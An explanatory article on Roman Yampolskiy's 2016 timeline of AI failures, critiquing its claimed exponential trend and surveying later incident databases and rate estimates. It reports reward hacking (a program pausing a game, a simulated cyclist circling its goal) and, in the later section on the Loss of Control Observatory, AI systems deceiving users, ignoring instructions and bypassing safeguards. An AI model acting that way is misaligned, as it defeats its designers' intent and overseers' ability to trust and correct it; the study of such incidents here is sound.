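# Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's 2016 timeline of AI failures and its extrapolation to superintelligence

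## The 2016 paper and its list of AI failures

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity: a Timeline of AI Failures* is a paper that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy posted online on 25 October 2016. It lists sixteen cases from 1959 to 2016 in which an artificial intelligence system got something wrong. Yampolskiy predicts that such failures will become steadily more frequent and more serious, and that a single failure of a system far more capable than people could be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery.

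Yampolskiy founded and directs the Cyber Security Lab at the University of Louisville, and the paper relies heavily on a comparison with computer security. A security team tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, but Yampolskiy thinks safety for a very powerful AI would require that no attack ever succeed, a standard he considers unattainable.

The byline includes a second name, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, with the address msspell@microsoft.com. This is probably a joke about the spell-checker in Microsoft's software, because the acknowledgements use the singular in "The author is grateful" and "his Facebook and Twitter contacts", and a footnote mentions "my average-selling book". The technology news site TechRepublic drew on the paper two months later in *Top 10 AI failures of 2016* (2016) and credited only Yampolskiy. The journal that published the expanded version also credits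 only him, although the abstract of that version still uses the phrase "the authors".

### What counts as an AI failure

Yampolskiy's predictions rest on a distinction between narrow AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. A narrow AI does one kind of task and cannot be moved to another without substantial redesign. For example, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, cannot sort mail. An AGI could switch between domains. Yampolskiy compares it to an average human, who can work as a cook, a driver or a babysitter after at most a little instruction. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes a superintelligence as an AI many times more intelligent than the smartest human. Yampolskiy treats the systems in all sixteen cases on the timeline as narrow.

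"Failure" also has a restricted meaning. Software and industrial robots have caused accidents, some of them deadly, since their early days, but Yampolskiy excludes most of these. For him, an AI failure comes from "the mistakes produced by the intelligence such systems are designed to exhibit". Image software that names the wrong object in a clear photograph would count, but a robot arm that drops a part because a bolt has sheared would not, since that fault is mechanical.

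AI failures are hard to separate from other software failures. Yampolskiy remarks that most of the "AI failures" in the press turn out to have other causes, such as bugs in code or mistakes in design. But rewarding a learning system for the wrong thing is also a mistake in design, and he counts the results of that as AI failures. He also concedes that, on the most extreme reading, any program with an "if" statement is a narrow AI and all its bugs are AI failures. The contents of the list therefore depend a good deal on the judgment of the person compiling it.

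Yampolskiy divides AI failures into two broad classes, according to when the mistake happens. In the learning phase, a system may learn something that merely correlates with what its designers wanted. His examples include a program that paused a game to avoid losing it, and one that repeatedly touched a football to collect credit for possession. Another comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 study, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which a simulated rider had to balance while steering to a goal. The rider learned by trial and error from numerical rewards and, in Yampolskiy's account, ended up riding in circles around its target. A reward could produce this behaviour if it gave the rider points for getting closer to the goal and took none away for moving farther from it. The rider would then earn points on every loop that swung towards the goal and back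 out, but would stop earning them once it arrived.

Yampolskiy's best-known example of a learning failure is probably false. It concerns a vision system that was supposed to recognise tanks in photographs but learned to recognise the backgrounds instead. He repeated it in 2017 as a story about the US Army. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story going back to 1992, finds no primary source for it. The versions disagree about what the network had learned (the weather, the time of day or how the film was developed), and the essay traces the story to a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s. Yampolskiy cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2008 that the story "might or might not be fact". The timeline does not depend on the story, which is an illustration in the text and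 not one of the sixteen entries. The problem it illustrates is real, though the essay argues that the story exaggerates it.

The other class covers mistakes in the performance phase, when the system is doing its job. Yampolskiy briefly points to a number of possible causes in earlier work, but he does not sort the timeline's entries into the two classes. Some would be hard to classify. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, was still learning from other users when it began posting racist messages, so it was in both phases at once.

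### The sixteen entries

Yampolskiy got some of his examples from contacts, whom he thanks in the acknowledgements. He included only failures of the intelligence a system was meant to have, and left out those due to hacking or other intentional causes. He listed only the first occurrence of each particular failure, even if the same problem came back in later years, so the list counts kinds of failure rather than individual events.

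The table restates in plain words the paper's entries, which are terse and often don't name the product. TechRepublic identified most of the systems behind the 2016 entries, and some details of the 2015 entries come from a later article by Yampolskiy.

| Year | Failure |
|---|---|
| 1959 | The General Problem Solver, a program meant to reason about problems of any kind, could not solve real-world ones |
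| 1982 | Software for making discoveries discovered how to cheat |
| 1983 | An early-warning system for nuclear attack reported an attack that was not happening |
| 2010 | Stock-trading software caused a trillion-dollar "flash crash" |
| 2011 | Apple's assistant Siri, told "call me an ambulance", began to address the user as Ambulance |
| 2013 | Neural networks for recognising objects saw objects in images of noise |
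| 2015 | An automatic email replier produced inappropriate answers, such as "I love you" to a business colleague |
| 2015 | A robot for grabbing car parts grabbed and killed a man |
| 2015 | Image-tagging software labelled black people as gorillas |
| 2015 | A filter for adult content let violent and sexual material through to children |
| 2016 | Northpointe's software for predicting reoffending "acted racist" |
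| 2016 | Computer-controlled characters in the game *Elite: Dangerous* made superweapons that its creators had not intended |
| 2016 | A Knightscope security robot ran into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping mall |
| 2016 | Google's AlphaGo lost a game of Go to the champion Lee Sedol |
| 2016 | A Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck, and the driver died |
| 2016 | Microsoft's chatbot Tay became abusive on Twitter |

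The entries vary greatly in seriousness. Two are deaths, while another is AlphaGo's loss of one game in a five-game match that it won. The entries are also thinly documented. Most are a single sentence with a footnote to a news story or web page, and the footnote for the flash crash mistakenly cites an article about the software for predicting reoffending.

Yampolskiy draws a general rule from the entries: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." He admits that it may seem trivial but calls it a powerful tool for prediction, and he uses it to predict future failures. Software that writes jokes will sometimes not be funny. Medical AI will misdiagnose some patients in ways a human doctor would not, and a robot explorer on Mars will misjudge the ground and fall into a crater. The rule explains why AlphaGo is on the timeline, since a program built to win at Go did not win. The rule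 does not predict how often a system will fail or how much harm will follow.

The prediction about frequency and seriousness is a separate and much stronger claim. In the fullest version, Yampolskiy expects AI failures "and premeditated malevolent AI incidents" to become more frequent and more serious in proportion to AI's capability. The timeline provides no support for the part about malevolent incidents, because his selection rules excluded intentional causes.

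### Later versions

The list went through several more editions. Yampolskiy cut it down for managers in *What Will Happen When Your Company's Algorithms Go Wrong?* (Harvard Business Review, 2017). This version has twelve entries, all from 2015 and 2016. Nine come from the original timeline and three are additions: a medical system that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as being at lower risk of dying, a program that exploited its reward signal to win a game without finishing it, and an AI-judged beauty contest that marked down contestants with dark skin. Tay appears in the introduction instead of the list. Yampolskiy writes there that internet trolls exploited vulnerabilities in the bot's code and fed it racist, homophobic and sexist content, an explanation that is hard to reconcile with the rule against intentional causes.

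The fullest version is the journal article, *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018), which *Foresight* published online on 27 November 2018 and in its March 2019 issue. Its timeline is much longer; Scott and Yampolskiy put it at several dozen failures. The article also defines failure as unacceptable performance and adds a list of causes. Taken alone, this definition is looser than the 2016 one because it concerns how well a system performed, not which part of it went wrong. The abstract repeats the original predictions almost word for word and presents the article as a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, took up that work on a larger scale from 2020.

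Another version appeared in 2020 on a website of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, under the title *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually*. It has twenty entries: the original sixteen, the three added in 2017, and a 1977 story-writing program that lacked common sense and produced the "wrong" stories. It keeps the same selection rules and the claim that the dates follow an exponential trend. Nothing on the list is later than 2016, even though the much longer journal version was already in print. The 2020 version is better read as a reissue of an early list than as an update, and it gives no evidence about what happened between 2016 and 2020. Yampolskiy returned to the subject in a chapter on accidents in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), a book on the broader question of whether people can control AI.

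### Classifying the failures

Peter Scott, of the Next Wave Institute, worked with Yampolskiy on a scheme to show whether two failures are alike, which a list by date cannot do. They started from Peter Neumann's older classification of computer risks, which they found too broad in some respects (it covers faulty wiring and acts of God) and too narrow in others. Their replacement codes each failure on four dimensions.

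The first dimension, consequences, covers whether the failure affected individuals, corporations or communities, and whether the effect was physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural. Agency is the degree of human intention behind the failure. Scott and Yampolskiy call a failure accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and negligent if somebody could have foreseen it but did not. The other options are intentional and malicious. Preventability ranges from trivial to impossible. The last dimension is the stage of the product's life at which the fault entered, from concept through design, development, testing and operation to decommissioning.

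They apply the scheme to several cases from the timeline. Here are their codes, spelled out, for the car-parts robot of 2015 and for Siri's mistake of 2011:

| Dimension | Robot that killed a worker | Siri and the ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Individual, physical | Individual, physical |
| Agency | Negligent | Accidental |
| Preventability | Preventable with some difficulty | Preventable with some difficulty |
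| Stage | Design | Development |

The robot's code places the fault in the design of a machine that would share its space with people, and it implies that someone should have foreseen the danger. Other codes are more debatable, and Scott and Yampolskiy acknowledge that judgments of agency and preventability are partly subjective. They include malice in their code for the flash crash because they attribute the crash partly to trades that somebody placed to mislead the trading programs. If that is right, the crash should not have qualified for the 2016 timeline.

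They also use much broader criteria than the timeline did. They include failures that may look no different from those of ordinary software, because they consider these close enough to AI to be instructive. Their examples include a flaw in Intel's chips and a digital exchange that lost $137 million when the only person who knew the master password died. They even include Chinese censorship software that works exactly as its owners intend, because many Western observers would consider the results harmful. A count that combined these cases with the original sixteen would mix different kinds of cases.

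The scheme has no scale of severity, which is a larger gap given what Yampolskiy predicts. The robot that crushed a man against a metal plate gets the same code for consequences as Siri misunderstanding a sentence, because physical consequences in this scheme range from inconvenience to loss of life. Siri's error could have mattered in an emergency, but Scott and Yampolskiy group it with failures most people would find cute. The code also doesn't capture how many people a failure affected, because "individual" describes the kind of target and can mean one person or every member of the human race. Elsewhere, the article charts the severity and scale of future scenarios, from autonomous weapons to self-replicating machines. Scott and Yampolskiy describe the chart as qualitative and not to scale, and they do not place any of the historical failures on it.

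## What the sixteen cases show and what they do not

Yampolskiy introduces the list by saying that "the timeline of AI Failures has an exponential trend". *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* contains no fitted curve or growth rate to support this. Scott and Yampolskiy later made a stronger claim, writing that the longer journal version showed "exponentially increasing frequency and severity". Published criticism of the 2016 paper by name is hard to find, so the objections below come mostly from the paper's text and footnotes, the later versions, and what is known about the individual cases.

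### The count

The table shows where the entries fall in the original list and in the 2020 version on the website Mind Matters.

| Period | 2016 paper | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–1983 | 3 | 4 |
| 1984–2009 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010–2014 | 3 | 3 |
| 2015 | 4 | 5 |
| 2016 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 16 | 20 |

If the entries had accumulated exponentially, the running total would have doubled at roughly regular intervals. In the 2016 paper, the total took 23 years to go from one to two (in 1982), 28 more to reach four (in 2010), five to pass eight (in 2015) and one to reach sixteen (in 2016). A single exponential curve describes this badly. It would be more accurate to say that Yampolskiy found very little before 2010 and a great deal in 2015 and 2016, which supply ten of the sixteen entries even though the paper came out in October 2016.

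That late cluster may partly reflect a real rise in failures, since companies were putting AI into many new products at the time. But the way Yampolskiy made the list would also tend to produce it. He cites a recent web page for each of the ten entries from 2015 and 2016, of which nine are news stories and one is a post on Google's Gmail blog. His contacts on Facebook and Twitter supplied examples, and people asked about AI failures in 2016 were probably more likely to remember that year's news than a conference paper from the 1990s.

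Yampolskiy acknowledges that the list "could be grown almost infinitely", depending on what one includes. This weakens his claim about the trend, because if he could have added entries for almost any year, the number in each year partly reflects where he looked and when he stopped.

### The empty years

The 26 years without an entry are the clearest sign of this, because the 2016 paper describes two failures from that period. One, from 1998, is the simulated bicycle rider that circled its target. The other is the program that kept touching a football to collect credit for possession, for which Yampolskiy cites a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. He presents both as AI failures in the paragraph before the list but leaves them out of the list without explanation.

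In the 2019 version, Yampolskiy adds six entries for 1984 to 2006, including software that discriminated against women and minorities in medical school admissions, and simulated creatures that grew tall and fell over instead of learning to walk. The first list therefore had a gap in those years at least partly because the search had missed these failures. Even with the six added to the original sixteen, the number of entries would still rise late, with ten in the last two years and nine in the three decades before them.

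In the later versions, Yampolskiy interprets the gaps differently, writing that the timeline points implicitly to "AI winters", periods when funding and interest in AI collapsed. This is partly plausible, since less AI in use should mean fewer failures. However, Scott and Yampolskiy note that far fewer vendors are willing to call their products AI during a winter, so the same failures could occur under another name. A winter also poorly explains the whole gap. The 2020 version still lists no failures between 1984 and 2009, yet its introduction cites a driverless car competition in 2004, a walking robot in 2005 and a perfect checkers program in 2007 as evidence that progress was accelerating.

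### Counting only first cases

Because Yampolskiy lists only the first case of each kind of failure, the timeline cannot show how often AI systems failed. Scott and Yampolskiy mention further flash crashes in 2015, for example, but this rule excludes them from the timeline. Likewise, wrong image labels would get one entry whether there had been one or a million.

Yampolskiy holds that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. If so, every new kind of product will add an entry at some point, and the list will grow as people find more uses for AI. The count could therefore rise even if each product were becoming more reliable.

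It isn't obvious how finely to divide the kinds of failure, either. The 2020 version has separate entries for image software that labelled black people as gorillas, crime-prediction software that "acted racist" and a beauty contest judge that marked down dark skin. Someone else might reasonably treat all three as racial bias and keep only the earliest.

The rule keeps repeats of the same few failures from filling up the recent years. This makes a rising trend harder to find, so the jump in 2015 and 2016 is somewhat more impressive than it would be without the rule. But if the compiler doesn't know about an earlier case, an old kind of failure enters the list under a recent date and makes the trend look steeper.

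The timeline seems to omit at least one early failure and to date another too late. In 1960, an American radar station in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a missile attack, 23 years before the false alarm on the list. The 2020 version dates the pneumonia system's mistake about asthma to 2015, when Rich Caruana and colleagues published a paper that discussed it, but researchers had found the problem in the 1990s, in the middle of the years with no listed failures.

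### Checking individual entries

The robot that killed a car-factory worker in 2015 is the hardest entry to reconcile with Yampolskiy's rules. He excludes most deaths caused by industrial robots, and his footnote links to an article on Kenji Urada, a Japanese worker killed by a robot in 1981. Scott and Yampolskiy mention another case, reported in 1984, in which a robot weighing over a tonne came up behind an operator without warning. They attribute such accidents, including the 2015 death, to a failure to consider that people and machines would share a space. If that explanation is right, the 2015 death is an ordinary industrial accident and doesn't belong on the list. Even if robot deaths do count as AI failures, it wasn't the first.

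The flash crash of May 2010 has a similar problem, and its footnote is misdirected, though Yampolskiy links to a relevant article elsewhere in the paper. Yampolskiy blames "complex AI stock trading software". American market regulators concluded in 2010 that an automated program triggered the crash by selling a large number of futures. The program followed a simple rule, which set the pace of selling by trading volume and took no account of price. The fast-trading programs that reacted to the sale have a better claim to be called AI, though it is debatable whether any one of them made a mistake. Years later, prosecutors charged a trader in London with placing deceptive orders that had contributed to the crash. That charge is consistent with Scott and Yampolskiy's code for the crash, which includes malice.

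Microsoft's chatbot Tay raises the same question more sharply. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some of its users, and Yampolskiy's own 2017 article for managers blamed trolls. Scott and Yampolskiy nevertheless code the episode as accidental rather than negligent, which is generous, since Microsoft let the bot learn from strangers on Twitter. The best argument for keeping Tay on the list is that the system's own learning produced the abuse, even though users provoked it. Yampolskiy doesn't say whether a deliberate trigger disqualifies a failure, but it probably does on a strict reading of his rule against "hacking or other intentional causes".

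The paper describes the Tesla crash only as "Self driving car had a deadly accident." Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, and the driver was supposed to keep watching the road. American accident investigators found in 2017 that the truck's driver had failed to give way, that the Tesla's driver had relied too heavily on the automation, and that Autopilot's design had allowed him to stop paying attention for long periods. They also found that the system was not designed to recognise a truck crossing the car's path. The machine's limits therefore contributed to the death, but it is hard to say that it failed at a task its designers had given it. Yampolskiy could not have known these findings in 2016, but the 2020 version still has "Self driving car collides with truck, kills occupant".

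AlphaGo's lost game is a different kind of event from these. The program lost one game out of five to Lee Sedol because he played a stronger move than it could handle, which shows a limit of its skill. Nobody was hurt, nothing malfunctioned, and a human player who beat Lee four games to one would have been celebrated. A game-playing program had also lost at this level before, when Deep Blue lost to the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1996.

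Siri's mistake about the ambulance is another borderline case. Yampolskiy's source for it is an article about a test of chatbots' common sense. The AI Incident Database's *Report 2471* page marks that article as "migrated to Issue", which means the editors no longer treat it as an incident.

The list still shows that AI systems had failed in many different settings by 2016, and several of the disputed cases are instructive whether or not they count as AI failures. But a trend based on sixteen entries is fragile when so many of them have doubtful dates or may not belong on the list.

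### Severity

It is even harder to find a trend in severity, because the paper has no scale for it and the answer depends on which scale one chooses. If one ranks the entries by the harm that could have followed, the worst is the Soviet false alarm of 1983. It comes third on the list, whereas the worst entry would come last if the failures were steadily worsening. Soviet satellites reported American missile launches, apparently because of sunlight reflecting off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false, and a different judgment might have contributed to a nuclear war.

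Ranking the cases by actual harm puts the false alarm at the bottom, and the two deaths, in 2015 and 2016, then support Yampolskiy's view. But serious harm appears only at the end of the timeline partly because he left out earlier cases. Besides the earlier robot deaths, these include the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, which Scott and Yampolskiy discuss. Yampolskiy's 2016 definition would defensibly exclude it as an ordinary software fault, but a list that included it would have serious physical harm near the start.

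Comparing the cases by cost doesn't settle the matter either. The "trillion dollar" figure for the flash crash refers to a temporary fall in the value of shares, though it makes the crash sound like the costliest entry by far. Scott and Yampolskiy put the drop at about 9% of the Dow Jones index, lasting 36 minutes.

### The story of the tanks

The tank-recognition story, which Yampolskiy cites as a learning failure, shows how an unverified failure becomes part of the record. It has no known primary source, but there is a first-hand account of how it may have started.

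*machine learning and unintended consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an email in which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalls a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier. A speaker there described training a network to detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin said the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, and he suggested that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. If his memory is accurate, the famous failure began as an objection from the audience, and nobody had shown that the network made the mistake.

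The most likely candidate for the original research is a project on aerial photographs that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall described in 1964. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* finds no failure in their paper. Their method removed differences in absolute brightness, so the system probably could not have made the error in the story. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it had worked well enough for the US Army to classify the final reports. The identification is circumstantial because Fredkin didn't name the speaker. *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post on the same question, adds that many people would have worked on such a project and none has come forward to correct the story.

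The story still appears in a later collection of failures, the AI Incident Database, where *Incident 29* warns that it is "potentially apocryphal". Other writers have been less careful. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called it a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when he retold it in a book the same year.

Something similar happened with a network that told wolves from dogs by detecting snow. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces this to a 2016 experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice what was wrong with it. By 2017, an article had presented the mistake as accidental.

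## Incident databases since 2016 and whether failures are increasing

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in November 2020. Yampolskiy and Catherine Olsson, who kept her own list of AI failures, supplied its first set of links, according to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*. A research assistant, Sam Yoon, searched Google for key words from those links, read the promising results on the first three pages, and added those with good information about a real event. McGregor (2021), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, credits Yampolskiy with incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate content. This is probably the case behind the timeline's 2015 entry about a filter that let violent and sexual material through to children.

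McGregor defines an AI incident as a situation in which an AI system caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm. The timeline instead included cases in which a system's intelligence had made a mistake. The AIID's definition would probably exclude seven of the timeline's sixteen entries. Nobody was harmed when the General Problem Solver failed at real-world problems, when the discovery software cheated, when neural networks saw objects in noise, or when AlphaGo lost a game. The superweapons in *Elite: Dangerous*, the email replier's "I love you" and Siri's misunderstanding are less clear cases, but any harm was slight. The false nuclear alarm of 1983 would stay as a near miss.

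The AIID also includes harm that people cause on purpose, which Yampolskiy left out. In September 2026, the newest entries on its front page included two police officers who had used a licence-plate reader to track partners or spouses. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, make up a large share of the database. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found 296 deepfake incidents up to September 2025, when the whole database held about 1,200. A rising AIID count therefore does not continue the timeline's count. It is more relevant to Yampolskiy's prediction about malevolent incidents, for which the timeline offered no evidence.

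### How each collection finds incidents

The AIID depends on volunteers who send in links, mostly to news articles, and on editors who decide what qualifies. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most of them send in stories they happen to come across. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* rates these records as higher in quality than automated ones, but slower to appear and skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases.

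The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies on software instead. It gathers clusters of news articles in many languages, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. The monitor processes news in four-day windows, so it may record one event several times if coverage lasts longer. Mengesha and colleagues also found that it includes general stories about a trend as well as reports of particular events.

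MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the AIID's entries by cause, type of risk and severity. It doesn't look for new incidents, so it has the same gaps in coverage as the AIID.

The Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs with British government backing, covers only cases in which AI systems deceive their users or act against their wishes. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe its method in *Scheming in the wild*. They collected 3.4 million posts from X that had an image or a link to a chatbot conversation attached. One language model discarded about 95% of the posts as irrelevant, and a second scored the rest from 0 to 9 on the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the behaviour. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents from the five months to 12 March 2026 that scored at least 5. The scoring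 instructions penalise jokes, promotions and ordinary errors, but a convincing fake screenshot could still get through.

These collections can also draw on each other. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* is a single entry in the OECD monitor for a news story about more than 300 incidents that the Observatory had counted in July 2026. An AI-generated note on the entry describes the harms as "direct and significant". But the Observatory stressed that most of the incidents it had recorded did no significant real-world harm, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), a news report on the same figures.

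AI companies know about far more incidents than outsiders do, but the figures they regularly publish are hard to use as incident counts. OpenAI and Anthropic have released figures such as the number of banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, point out that these numbers rise when a company invests more in detection and include harm the company prevented.

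Legal duties to report incidents are narrow and will probably add little to the public record. Mengesha and colleagues describe the law as of May 2026. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems and the general-purpose models it classes as posing systemic risk. These reports go to different authorities, and the Act doesn't require anyone to combine or publish them. California's law applies only to a handful of leading developers, and covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. A similar New York law applies from 2027. Neither state requires public disclosure.

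### The count

All three collections that gather their own incidents have recorded sharp rises.

| Collection | What it counts | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Harms and near harms involving AI, worldwide | 233 in 2024, 362 in 2025 |
| OECD monitor | AI incidents in the news, worldwide | 435 in January 2026, the highest month up to then |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Deceptive or disobedient AI behaviour reported on X | 158 in June 2026, 306 in July 2026 |

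The AIID and OECD figures come from Stanford HAI, which also reports that the AIID's yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 109 new incident numbers from February to April 2026, the last of which was 1470. By 19 September the numbering had reached 1697. However, some new numbers belong to old events, such as a police case from 2022 and a knife attack from 2024 that were both added that September. The totals for past years can therefore still rise.

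The Observatory's exact figures are less well sourced. Eastern Eye reports only that July's total was above 300 and almost twice June's. An anonymous web summary, *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, gives 306 for July, up 93.67% on June, which implies 158 for June. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had already found 319 incidents between 9 February and 12 March. If the Observatory still counts in the same way, July's near-doubling only returned the number to about its late-winter level after a fall.

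A business survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey provides a check that doesn't depend on journalists or social media. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This could reflect a real increase, or it could mean that firms with AI incidents were using more AI or keeping better records.

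Mengesha and colleagues explain why none of these counts can show by itself whether AI is becoming less safe. A count mixes together people's willingness to notice and report incidents, the amount of AI in use, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. They call the second of these exposure, meaning the opportunity for harm, which one might measure in users, conversations or miles driven. The third is the incident rate. In simplified form:

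recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × share of incidents recorded

Suppose use of a product triples, the incident rate per use halves, and people become twice as likely to report an incident. The number of recorded incidents would triple even though each use had become safer.

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where a count based on news reports can be checked against mandatory reports. California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AIID's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID recorded at most four incidents in a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it only to 0.20.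 Some mismatch is expected, because the AIID covers more places than California and was never meant to include every minor collision. Even so, its monthly count would have been a poor guide to self-driving collisions in the state.

### The incident rate

Aviation has long had the data needed to calculate accident rates. McGregor cites an estimate that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Researchers have only recently tried to calculate similar rates for AI, and they have had to improvise most of the data on how much AI is used.

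As an example, Mengesha and colleagues consider conversations in which American users sought support from a chatbot for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage such thoughts or behaviour.

The researchers first searched the databases, where a language model found two matching AIID entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. It estimated that the 2024 entries covered two cases of harm and that the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase comes from two entries about general patterns: a statement by OpenAI on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Only six of the twelve entries for 2025 concerned individual people. The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates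 and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They then estimated the totals from other data. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to all American chatbot users, which they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million by December 2025. They used OpenAI's tests of successive models to estimate that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December.

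| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesirable response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Undesirable share (incident rate) | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

By these estimates, total harm rose while the rate fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues class this pattern as "mitigating", with medium confidence. When they allowed for errors in their inputs, this pattern was the most likely, at 58.6%. The chance that the rate had risen was 9.8%, and in the remaining 31.6% of cases the changes were too small to classify.

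That confidence looks somewhat too high. The calculation takes the whole fall in the rate from OpenAI's tests of its own newer models and applies it to every other chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers. OpenAI also ran those tests on "challenging" conversations, so the real share of bad responses may have been much lower than 60%. The example is more useful for showing that harm and risk per use can move in opposite directions than for measuring either.

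Trout and colleagues made a broader comparison of incidents and usage for what they call frontier AI, roughly the large general-purpose models and the products built on them. They built an index of each, set both to 1 in 2023, and tracked them to 2025. The incident index averages four series: AIID entries, OpenAI's disclosures, Anthropic's disclosures and lawsuits. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text and other data that models processed, and business spending on model access, with the spending given double weight.

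By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio with one or two of the series left out, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. It rose sharply in the version that left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, where company disclosures were the only measure of incidents. They attribute this rise partly to missing data for 2023.

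The reported decline is plausible, but its size is doubtful. The incident index combines actual harm with allegations in lawsuits and misuse that companies stopped. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AIID misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine and less newsworthy, which would make the decline look steeper than it was. The usage index overstates growth in use, because newer "reasoning" models process far more text for the same task. The one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller change. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. Trout and colleagues suggest that better detection might be hiding a larger improvement there.

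Their employers also have an interest in the result. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the index, and several co-authors work for insurers or insurance brokers. Others work for OpenAI and Anthropic. The report argues that insurers should cover AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and a falling incident rate makes that business look more viable. However, Trout and colleagues describe their data and its biases in detail, and call their conclusion "directional but not definitive".

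Results for particular uses of AI are mixed. Abraham and colleagues divided self-driving incidents by the miles driven in California from late 2020 to late 2024. The number of incidents was flat, and the rate per mile trended downwards, but not statistically significantly (p = 0.274). They also found a lasting increase in deepfake incidents from March 2022, after adjusting for public interest and the availability of the tools. They measured availability by the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is a rough proxy for the number of deepfakes people make.

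The Observatory's data gives the best reason to think that the failure rate might be rising. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that monthly incidents grew 4.9-fold between the first and last months of their study, while posts that seemed to be about such behaviour grew only 1.7-fold, so more talk about the subject would not easily explain the increase. However, neither figure measures how much people were using AI agents. If use grew about fivefold over those months, incidents could have increased as much with no change in how often an agent misbehaved.

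The evidence leans towards a falling failure rate for everyday chatbot use, but it is much less certain for agents. These studies are less independent than they may appear, because Sean McGregor, who wrote the 2021 paper introducing the AIID, co-authored the studies by Mengesha, Trout and Abraham.

### Severity

Trout and colleagues believe that the incident rate is falling while individual incidents are getting worse. Their first example is from 2022, when Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search results, which the company said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since brought a growing number of wrongful death suits against AI companies. Trout and colleagues also point to recent models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, which increases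 the damage that misuse could do.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's argument about future damage is stronger than their evidence of a trend so far, which consists of a few striking cases, including claims that no court had yet decided. The worst case on record also tends to get worse as cases accumulate, even if the typical case doesn't change, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village.

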